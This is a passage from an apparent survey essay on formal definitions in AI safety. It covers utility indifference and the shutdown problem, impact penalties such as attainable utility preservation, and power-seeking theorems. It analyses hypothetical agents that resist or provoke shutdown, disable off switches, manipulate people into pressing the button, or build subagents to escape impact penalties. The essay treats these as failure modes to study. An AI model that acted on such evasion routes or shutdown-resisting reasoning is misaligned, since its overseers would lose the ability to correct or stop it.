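The formula also fails the ban on provocation. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of U_N without a press is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the compensation gives the agent 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, though this doesn't make heads any more likely. By the same reasoning, an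 agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that someone shuts it down.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still wide open. They wrote down their requirements before testing the formula, then published proofs that it failed to meet them, which is roughly how Goldreich said careful cryptographers work. It would therefore be unfair to say they chose a definition to make a theorem true. They did choose the setting because it was tractable, with a single button, three steps and a U_S already specified correctly. They called this last assumption unrealistic, because it is hard to say what safe shutdown means for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

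### Indifference and humility

Some alignment researchers object that utility indifference treats only the symptoms of the problem. The idea of an AI system that accepts shutdown appealed to them because of the intuition that a good system would be intellectually humble. A system that took seriously that its goals might be wrong would see a press of the shutdown button as a sign that it had made a mistake. It would have a reason to keep the button working and to tell its makers things that might lead them to press it. An indifferent agent doesn't treat a press as evidence of a mistake, so it lacks this reason.

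These critics add that if people only want an agent that accepts shutdown, there may be more direct ways to get one. The agent could be uncertain about what is valuable and learn from its makers, or it could adopt its users' preferences about when it should stop. Someone who prefers indifference should explain why these approaches would not work.

Soares and colleagues argued that the simplest kind of uncertainty doesn't make an agent accept correction. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it is uncertain only about the facts its formula refers to, not about the formula itself. This is a good objection to that design, but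 it also supports the critics, because it implies that an agent would need to doubt the formula itself, and indifference doesn't provide that doubt either.

*Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay on an alignment forum, stays closer to the informal idea. It suggests an AI system that scores each plan both by how many paperclips it leads to and by how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control". Plans to disable the button, or to build a successor that ignores it, would fit the concept badly. The essay acknowledges that how a system would apply such a concept in strange situations is a hard and open question.

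One commenter called the proposal far too abstract and urged the author to write it in mathematics for a toy environment. Otherwise, the commenter argued, critics have to make the proposal precise themselves, and its defenders can then reply that they meant something else. This is a strong argument. Soares and colleagues could find the faults in utility indifference because they had written an exact formula. But they could check it only against the requirements they had also written down, which did not include humility.

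### The conflict with sensible betting

The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* tests two conditions that seem to follow from the five requirements. Weak indifference requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it leads to more expected U_N both when someone presses the button and when nobody does. Otherwise the agent would be giving up U_N to influence the button. The sane pure bets condition requires the agent to choose the action with more expected U_N when two actions make a press equally likely, as an agent that pursues its normal work well would.

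The post uses a story about a war, but its numbers also fit a shutdown button. Suppose an agent can behave reassuringly, which makes the chance that someone presses the button 10%, or alarmingly, which makes it 90%. The agent must also bet on whether someone will press it. A winning bet pays 1, and betting on the more likely result carries a fee of 0.1.

| Behaviour and bet | Chance of a press | U_N if pressed | U_N if not pressed | Expected U_N |
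|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring, bets on a press | 10% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, bets on no press | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Alarming, bets on no press | 90% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Alarming, bets on a press | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

An agent that behaves reassuringly should bet on no press, because 0.8 is more than 0.1. But if it bets on no press, it gets 0.1 more by behaving alarmingly, whether or not someone presses the button, so weak indifference requires it to switch. An agent that behaves alarmingly should bet on a press, again because 0.8 is more than 0.1, but then it gets 0.1 more by behaving reassuringly in either case. These preferences form a cycle, so no consistent agent can meet both conditions in every situation.

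The 2015 formula satisfies weak indifference but violates the betting condition. The agent would take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if a press is very likely. If somebody presses it, the compensation gives the agent the same utility as if nobody had, so the loss of a million paperclips doesn't affect its decision.

The post's author doesn't conclude that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. Both conditions are only possible formalizations of the 2015 requirements, and the author suggests looking for agents that break one of them in limited, harmless ways. A commenter argued that corrigibility shouldn't include the betting condition. In the commenter's example, an AI system that wants to raise human intelligence can either run careful studies with people's cooperation or release a virus that makes people more intelligent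 and also makes them love the AI. Nobody presses the button in either case, and the virus works sooner, so the betting condition favours the virus.

Another commenter rejected indifference and thought that a corrigible agent should want to shut down when its users want it to. Someone replied that if such an agent has any other reason to keep running, it also has a reason to influence what its users want, which it could do by seeming helpful as well as by being helpful.

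The proof is valid, and it is useful because it quickly shows what any proposed solution must give up. Its implications for corrigibility depend on the two conditions, and the virus example is good evidence that the betting condition leaves out something people care about.

### Proofs that a corrigible agent exists

Holtman thinks people have read too much into the 2015 failure. Soares and colleagues proved that one method fails, not that every method must fail. He is right, and the betting proof doesn't change this, since it rules out only a pair of conditions.

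*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a safety layer that can be added to any utility-maximizing agent. Holtman proved that an agent with this layer meets all five of the 2015 requirements and a sixth of his own. His agent can build other agents and new equipment, and it has a reason to protect the key parts of the layer. The proofs apply to what he calls non-hostile universes. In a hostile one, other forces may be strong enough to break the agent's safety features.

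He has also explained the 2015 failure as a mistake about conditional probability. The formula uses the average value of U_N in the cases where nobody presses the button. In his view it should use the value U_N would have had in the actual case if nobody had pressed it. When the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, that value is 0, not 10. The agent then expects 5 with or without the arm, so it has no reason to build it. This correction doesn't stop the agent from making reckless bets on the button. If somebody presses it, the agent still gets the utility it would have had if nobody had pressed it, and in that case it would have won its bet.

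Holtman, who proved that an agent could meet the five requirements, reports that a later paper of his describes an agent that provably meets them all and yet is "less corrigible than we would ideally like". This is the most direct evidence that the requirements are not a faithful definition of corrigibility.

A critic objected that Holtman's "corrigible" meant only that an agent had certain formal properties. Holtman broadly agreed, and said that mathematicians often use a word in both a formal and an informal sense. He has since tried to avoid the word in technical papers because people mean different things by it. His *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) states that its safety layer "does not aim or claim to fully eliminate all dangers" that come from human error.

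Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose dropping the ban on provocation and giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. If the system became able to escape human control, it would use its abilities to switch itself off, which would also warn people that it had become dangerous. Such a system might manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button, a worry raised in 2015, but they argue that this is not so serious, partly because a system that can reach its own off-button would push it. Their proposal suits someone who mainly wants dangerous systems to stop, but it keeps much less of the original idea, in which people decide when to make a correction and the system helps them.

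### Thornley's theorems as a guide

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. He sets out three impossibility theorems about agents that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Unlike the 2015 theorems, they do not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

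Roughly, Thornley's First Theorem is that agents that prefer the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and agents that prefer a press will try to cause one. The Second is that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The Third is that patient agents will give up something now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more. This is a problem because useful work often takes patience.

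Each theorem depends on conditions that seem innocuous, and an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them. Thornley suggests asking, for each condition, whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether doing so would help keep the agent shutdownable. At first glance, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. Developers can use theorems like these without believing that the conditions describe real AI systems, because the theorems narrow down which properties a shutdownable agent has to lack.

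Thornley also distinguishes two ways of having no preference, indifference and what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs at the same salary will take whichever one offers a dollar more. Someone who can't rank a career in medicine above or below one in music has a preferential gap, and an extra dollar need not settle the matter. Indifference was therefore only one exact version of "does not care about the button", much as Carnap found two exact versions of "confirms". An indifferent agent dismantles its button to gain 0.1, but an agent with a preferential gap might not. Thornley's notion of shutdownability is narrower than corrigibility, which he notes also requires an agent to repair the button, to accept being modified by people, and to keep doing both as it changes itself or creates other agents.

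### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution in a model called the off-switch game. In each round, an AI assistant can act at once, wait for a human to approve its action, or switch itself off. It gets five scores: for waiting, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. The scores' weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety scores.

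Suppose the weights are 1 for waiting for approval, 0.5 for the switch, 0.4 for truthfulness, 0.3 for low impact and 0.01 for the task, and the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10. The assistant scores 1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, so acting without approval lowers its score by 2. The most it could gain by acting is 1.8, made up of 0.5 from the switch, 0.8 from truthfulness, 0.3 from low impact and 0.2 from the task, so it waits.

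Nayebi's theorem for a single round covers more of the informal concept than utility indifference does. In it, the assistant defers to people, leaves the off switch working and makes only true statements. But the proof is fairly easy because the score for waiting rewards the behaviour the theorem is about. Giving a real AI system those scores is harder, and Nayebi accepts that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi also proves that an assistant can be corrigible and still do harm on average. For the assistant to benefit people, the human has to switch it off whenever its action would be worse than shutting down.

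The extension to many rounds also covers other agents that the assistant creates. The 2015 agent had no reason to make the machines it built obey the button. In Nayebi's model, new agents inherit the assistant's values by definition, so the assistant never chooses whether to pass them on. This assumption is reasonable if engineers can enforce it. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a hacked agent will ever break the rules, although inspectors can check whether it does so within a limited number of steps.

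The theorem for many rounds also requires the agent to be very short-sighted. The safety margins must be larger than 2 × W × γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and W is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The low-impact margin is always smaller than the low-impact weight, which is the smallest of the four, so W is more than four times that margin. The condition can therefore hold only if γ / (1 − γ) is less than 1/8, which means that γ is less than 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for less than 1/81 of its size, so the agent hardly plans ahead. Thornley's Third Theorem suggests that patient agents are the ones that will give up utility to interfere with the button.

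## Impact measures as a definition of side effects

In Nayebi's model, one of the assistant's five scores rewards it for having little impact on the world, which requires a definition of impact. People usually manage without one, by doing the task and disturbing nothing else. A cleaner asked to mop a family's kitchen knows not to throw away the letters on the table, although nobody mentioned them. But a reward function that scores only the floor gives an agent no reason to leave the letters alone, and no designer could list everything the agent should not disturb.

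*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) starts with two examples. An agent that has to cross a room quickly breaks a vase in its way, and an agent that has to make an omelette breaks some eggs. Neither can undo what it did, but only the broken vase is a side effect, because the agent could have walked around it. An impact measure is a formula meant to capture this difference without listing specific objects. It scores how much an agent changes the world, and the agent receives a penalty in proportion to the score.

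### Choosing a baseline

Most impact measures fit one form:

- total reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world used for comparison, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and the weight λ sets how much that distance counts. Suppose the agent loses 5 points of reward for breaking something. It will walk around a vase rather than break it for a shortcut worth 1 point, but it will break eggs to make an omelette worth 50.

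The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for every lasting change from that state therefore takes the dish off the belt, although its task has nothing to do with sushi. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

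The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere, but this baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. An agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the vase off the belt and loses 0.3 for each step in which the vase differs from the baseline. Over five steps, an agent that keeps the vase off the belt loses 1.5 and ends with −0.5. If it puts the vase back after one step, it loses 0.3 and ends with 0.7. So the best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then let the vase break, which researchers call offsetting.

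Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once. If the formula also compares outcomes a few steps ahead, putting the vase back adds another penalty of 0.3, because the vase would have stayed safe if the agent had done nothing.

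| What the agent does | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 |

But some offsetting is good, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Neither baseline distinguishes closing the door, which undoes a step towards the task, from putting the rescued vase back, which undoes the point of the task. Other researchers suggested going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the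 agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that such an agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, because its rewards would stop.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that, with doing nothing as the baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but that baseline is specific to driving, and they wanted a definition that worked for any task.

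### Choosing a measure of deviation

The simplest way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. By this measure one broken vase is as bad as a hundred, because the agent can't repair either. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, measures how many states the agent has cut itself off from:

- d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0)

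In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room holds two vases, each either intact or broken, which makes four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After it breaks one vase it can reach two, so d is 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach only one, so d is 0.75.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which the agent doesn't pursue but which the formula uses to measure its options. It does this with Q-values. As the podcast AXRP (2021) explains, a Q-value measures how well an agent can achieve a goal if it takes a particular action in its present state. The new reward is:

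- R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|) / (average of Q_i(s, ∅))

Here s is the state, a is the action, ∅ means doing nothing, and the averages run over the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues use sums instead of averages, which gives the same ratio. Dividing by the second average makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could have achieved.

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, a clean floor and neatly stacked pallets, and can score 10 on each if it does nothing now. If it drives through a tin of paint, it can score only 4 on the floor but still 10 on the pallets. The average change is 3, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 3/10, or 0.3. A detour delays any cleaning slightly, which lowers the floor score to 9.8 and gives a penalty of 0.01. If the direct route earns 1 and the detour earns 0.9, their scores after the penalty are 0.7 and 0.89, so the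 robot takes the detour.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues justify this with the shutdown problem. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A formula that counted only losses would not penalize this. But Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains can also hinder changes people want.

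When Turner first described AUP in 2018, he considered measuring the goals that people could still achieve. He decided that this was complicated and that the agent's own abilities worked better as a proxy. But an action can reduce what people can do while barely changing what the agent can do. If a robot locks a family's workshop with a code that only the robot knows, its own options hardly change, so AUP gives it almost no penalty, although the family can't get in.

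### What the proofs cover

Turner and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q-values from experience, converges to fixed values with the AUP reward. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and an agent that keeps exploring. It holds for any finite set of auxiliary goals for which the penalty is defined, including goals unrelated to anything people care about, so it is no evidence that the penalty tracks side effects.

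Turner's 2018 post tried to prove something closer to the concept. Its theorem states that if an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could achieve some other goal. Turner concluded that the penalty applies to every useful action. A commenter found the proof unclear and showed that the result was easy to get. Turner had allowed every computable way of scoring a history of actions and observations. One of these gives 1 to histories in which the agent takes the action in question and 0 to histories in which it does nothing. So every action changes the score for some goal, whether the agent is making tea or burning down the kitchen. Turner acknowledged that the theorem didn't establish that the measure would meaningfully penalize every action with a large impact.

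### What the gridworld experiments found

Researchers tested these measures in gridworlds, which are small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues used the sushi and vase worlds and a third in which the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner for good. A score of 1 means that the agent did what the designers wanted, and 0 means that it did the thing they were worried about. The results for the discounted version of relative reachability, which also counts how long a state takes to reach, were:

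| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Good | 0 | Good |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

Agents without any penalty already did well in the sushi and vase worlds, so those worlds test whether a penalty causes harm. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents harm. There, the cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back, scored 0 with every baseline.

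Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five worlds, each with a different possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet that was no threat to anyone. A score hidden from the agent added 1 for completing the task and subtracted 2 for causing the side effect. AUP got the best outcome in all five worlds. Versions that used a different baseline or penalized only losses failed in at least one. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled the off switch, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, which makes the penalty for disabling it now small. They calculated that the penalty in such a case is 1 instead of 1 / (1 − γ), which is 250 with their discount factor of 0.996.

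Turner and colleagues had chosen the auxiliary goals at random, so the formula contained no information about crates or people, and as few as five random goals were enough. They took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. If so, protecting arbitrary goals would also protect the ones people care about. In 2020 Turner and two colleagues applied the method to more complex simulated environments, where a single auxiliary goal was enough to make the agent cautious.

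The gridworld results have several limits. Most of the agents in Turner's comparison had perfect models of their worlds. The researchers designed the worlds around failures they had already thought of, and Krakovna and colleagues say there may be others. For each world, the researchers also tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. Nobody has such a measure for the real world, and a designer who did could train the agent on it directly.

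Turner and colleagues suggest setting the weight without such a score by starting high and reducing it until the agent does something useful. In their worlds, no agent with a weight above 1 chose to finish its task by reaching the goal. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this method is safe in general, because the range of weights that are both safe and useful may be so narrow that an agent goes from doing nothing to doing damage in one reduction.

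### The dispute over value-agnostic measures

The random goals mattered because Turner wanted an impact measure to be value-agnostic, meaning that its definition should not depend on what people value. He listed this in 2018 among the properties a good measure should have. He reasoned that people will need impact measures if they fail to teach AI systems human values, and that a measure relying on the same teaching would fail at the same time.

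He also wanted the measure to work for any goal, in any environment and under any description of the world. This generality makes theorems easier to state and prove. A theorem about AUP can cover any finite MDP and any finite set of auxiliary rewards without referring to specific objects such as vases. Mathematicians couldn't calculate with a definition that depended on people's opinions until someone had written those opinions down.

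Turner then checked AUP against his own list and ticked every property, though a tick could mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true". A critic replied that a penalty large enough to outweigh the benefit of any action would satisfy all but one of the properties. An agent with that penalty would do nothing, and the list did not require the agent to be useful. The critic expected it to be hard for any measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. Turner later stopped endorsing the list as a way of grading impact measures.

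A more basic objection is that what counts as a side effect depends on people's values. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases a tonne of poison and another, equally productive, releases ten tonnes of oxygen, the system chooses the poison. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, because a large penalty shuts the plant down and a small one still favours the poison. They add that the same kind of penalty would discourage a system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if this cost nothing.

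An impact measure's result also depends on which details of the world it includes. A robot that crosses a room moves countless air molecules that nobody can put back. Its heat slightly changes the weather, and a person it delays may catch a different train and meet a different partner. If the measure includes such effects, every action has an enormous impact. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the agent will then either do nothing or, if the penalty's weight is small, receive a penalty that doesn't distinguish a hurricane from ordinary changes in the weather. Leaving out the molecules avoids this problem, but the measure would then miss poisonous gas filling the room. Somebody has to decide which details matter, and that decision depends on what people care about.

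This objection also weakens the evidence from random goals. The gridworlds' designers had already left out the air and kept the crate, the person and the vase. If only the crate and the agent can move, a random goal has to be about the crate or the agent. In the real world, most random goals would reward particular arrangements of molecules.

Some defenders reply that a measure can depend partly on human values, as long as it is easier to get right than a full account of them. For example, a system could learn what to leave alone from how people have already arranged their rooms. Krakovna and colleagues themselves suggested giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. Turner argued that building an AI system that does only small things shouldn't require anyone to spell out everything people dislike. These replies are reasonable, but the first gives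 up the generality that made the definition attractive.

Another reply concerns chaos. An agent that breaks a vase becomes worse at any goal that involves having a vase, even if no two futures contain the same arrangement of air. This works if some of the auxiliary goals involve vases, and in a realistic model a person probably has to choose those goals. Lindner and colleagues mention a different remedy, which compares the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, averaged over all the disturbances the agent did not cause. In 2021 they knew of no working version.

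### Subagents

Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference, found a way around AUP that would work even if everyone agreed on how to describe the world. In his *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, an agent on a grid earns a reward once a robot reaches a blue button. Its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and it is penalized when its ability to do so changes. The agent is next to the parts of another robot, which he calls a subagent.

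The agent builds the subagent and programs it to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During construction, the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so it receives no penalty. After that, the agent does nothing, which the stepwise baseline never penalizes, while the subagent does whatever it was built to do.

Looking further ahead closes only part of this loophole. Suppose the formula calculates what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more turns. Since the agent really is doing nothing, the subagent can't behave well in the calculation and badly in reality. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains that the stepwise baseline then works like an inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. The subagent must not press the red button but can stand next to it, so a rule meant to stop the agent from gaining the power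 to do something now only forbids using that power.

With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching a red button eight squares away has a value of 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the agent walks to within two squares, the value rises to 0.81 and the agent is penalized for the difference. If it sends the subagent instead, the agent itself is still eight squares away and receives no penalty.

Armstrong traced the problem to the definition. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can avoid it by restricting its own future actions, even without a subagent. If it could lock its steering before walking past the red button, it would be unable to turn towards the button, so its measured ability would never rise.

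The trick defeats the penalty for gaining ability, but not the penalty for losing it. AUP penalizes both, so an agent has to meet more constraints at once, though Armstrong thought that a capable one could probably still manage. Losing the penalty for gains is more worrying, because Turner and colleagues had included it to keep an agent from avoiding shutdown. In 2018 Turner had suggested ruling out evasive tricks in general by penalizing any step that doesn't bring the agent closer to its main goal. But building a robot that will press the blue button does bring the agent closer, so this rule would not penalize it.

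### How Turner's view changed

Turner never claimed that AUP was ready for very advanced AI, but in 2018 he wrote that he would be quite surprised if its central idea were wrong. He later rewrote the argument to focus on power, reasoning that an agent with the wrong goal is dangerous mainly because it gains the means to pursue that goal at people's expense, so it should be penalized for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. At the end of that series of posts, he gave a 25% chance that a simple formula solves catastrophe avoidance, and a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves side effects for a very wide range of real tasks in systems less capable than people.

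After finishing his doctorate in 2022, he was much harsher about AUP. He still liked the experiments, but he called it pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence and wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He said he had stayed with well-defined problems because they were comfortable and proving new theorems felt good, and he thought this was a mistake whether or not the theorems were useful. This is unusually direct testimony that the appeal of theorems can influence what a researcher works on, though it comes from one person looking back after he had become hopeful about a different approach.

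Other researchers give the work more credit than Turner did. One reviewer of the 2018 post had not expected anyone to make so much progress on impact measures, and said the post had clarified the workings of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. Turner's study of attainable utility also led him to POWER, the quantity in his later theorems, which shows that a definition can be fruitful in Carnap's sense even if it fails as a safety measure.

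Some critics doubted that even a perfect impact measure would help much. They expected people to need AI systems for large tasks, such as negotiating agreements or keeping up with rapid change, which a system that avoids large effects can't do. Turner answered that limiting what each system can do would at least slow events down and make surprises less likely.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have kept the comparison with doing nothing, but several have changed what the penalty protects or who decides its strength. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values in AUP. It adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, while the system is running, using conformal methods, which set a threshold from a record of past results. This gives a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes happen in the long run, which is closer to what people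 want to know than a proof that Q-learning converges. But somebody has to say which outcomes are undesirable, so the guarantee is not value-agnostic.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and tries to penalize only changes for the worse. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes AUP for protecting the agent's own options, which is the problem in the workshop example. Its method prioritizes a limit on harm to the recipient of a system's care over the other objectives. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise starts from people's power to shape what happens to them. The drawback is that the AI system needs a model of how people behave given their goals, which AUP was designed to do without.

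The measures also remain hard to apply outside simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that they require an agent to observe the state of its environment, which nobody can do completely in the open-ended settings where advanced agents work. The paper still supports research on impact measures, but recommends other safeguards that rely on weaker assumptions.

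*HarvestBench* (2026) stipulates that killing an animal is a side effect, instead of defining side effects in general. It gives agents built on large language models a task in which they can kill animals, and avoiding this takes extra fuel. The instructions never mention the harm, so the benchmark measures how much fuel an agent will use to prevent a side effect it wasn't told about. The result can't be extended to broken vases or poisoned air, but the definition is also much less likely to differ from the concept.

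## Power-seeking theorems and what they prove about power

Turner and others built impact measures to penalize gains in ability because they expected capable agents to seek such gains for almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the best-known version of this idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. He argued that some means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An AI system that makes paperclips and one that searches for prime numbers would both do better with more computers, and neither could continue if somebody switched it off.

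The thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. The philosopher David Thorstad treats these as separate claims in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made one of the earliest attempts to prove something like Bostrom's thesis. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent moves resources among them to maximize the sum of its utilities for all the regions. They proved that an agent indifferent to a region will take resources from it if this increases its utility elsewhere. An agent that cares about the region will do the same once the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. For example, if the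 condition of a region where people live can change the agent's utility by at most 3, the agent will take the region's resources to gain 4 elsewhere.

Thorstad finds these results plausible but not novel, comparing the agent's behavior to how he treats coffee beans. He adds that designers presumably choose how much the agent cares about each region. If they gave the human region a large weight, the same theorems would show that the agent moves resources into it. The model also assumes that resources raise the agent's utility, which is close to what Bostrom wanted to establish.

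### POWER as an average over goals

Turner and four colleagues wanted to derive power-seeking without assuming anything about resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with finite MDPs in which the agent always knows its current state. They rewrote the paper several times before publishing it in 2021. They start from a view that some philosophers hold, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and define:

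- POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average reward per step. The robot vacuum described earlier got a reward of 1 in the kitchen, and the hall had an optimal value of 9 with γ = 0.9. For that one reward function, the formula gives the hall 0.1/0.9 × (9 − 0) = 1, because the robot can be in the kitchen from the next step on.

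POWER is the average of such results over many reward functions. Suppose each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the robot loses its wheels in the dock, it gets the dock's reward, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two rooms, the better one averages 2/3. From the hall it can choose among all three, and the best averages 3/4. More options therefore mean more POWER. Attainable utility preservation tracks an agent's ability to achieve particular goals, while POWER averages that ability over many goals.

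Turner and colleagues compared their definition with an older one called empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions determine what it observes a fixed number of steps later. In one simple environment, empowerment alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even, while POWER converges to a single value. In another pair of environments, empowerment is the same, although only one lets the agent collect two rewards independently. POWER matches intuition in these cases, which is some evidence that it is the more faithful definition.

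Turner and colleagues also report a case where POWER gives the wrong result. POWER assumes an optimal policy, and some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so a person who enters a lottery has a great deal of POWER. Hardly anyone would say that person has the power to win. They suggested a second version that uses the policies an agent knows how to find, but their main theorems are about the original.

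POWER also measures only what the agent can do, while Bostrom's readers worry about machines that gain power over people. Someone who learns to play the violin gains POWER without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

### What "most reward functions" means

A state's POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If every one of them rewards only being switched off, the off state has the most POWER. Early versions of the theorems avoided this by assuming that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution, as in the vacuum example. Turner and colleagues later dropped this assumption. Instead, they take any reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of these permutations favour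 each action.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with three outcomes from Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. The same counting applies to a robot that can shut down, or stay on and settle in the kitchen or the study. Suppose the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0.

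| Reward for off | Reward for kitchen | Reward for study | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is optimal in four of the six arrangements. The same is true for any three different numbers, because each place has the highest reward in two of the six arrangements and the robot has to stay on to reach two of the three places. If the robot could settle in ten places besides being off, shutting down would be optimal in one in eleven of the arrangements.

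The main theorem of 2021 extends this counting to larger and more complicated worlds. It compares two sets of long-run behaviours, such as staying in one place forever or going round a loop, and needs four conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and rewards depend only on the state.
- The agent maximizes its average reward over an endless run, so rewards along the way don't matter.
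- By swapping the labels of some states, one can turn every behaviour in the smaller set into a behaviour in the larger set.
- No other worthwhile long-run behaviour uses the same states as the behaviours in the two sets.

For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements then make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

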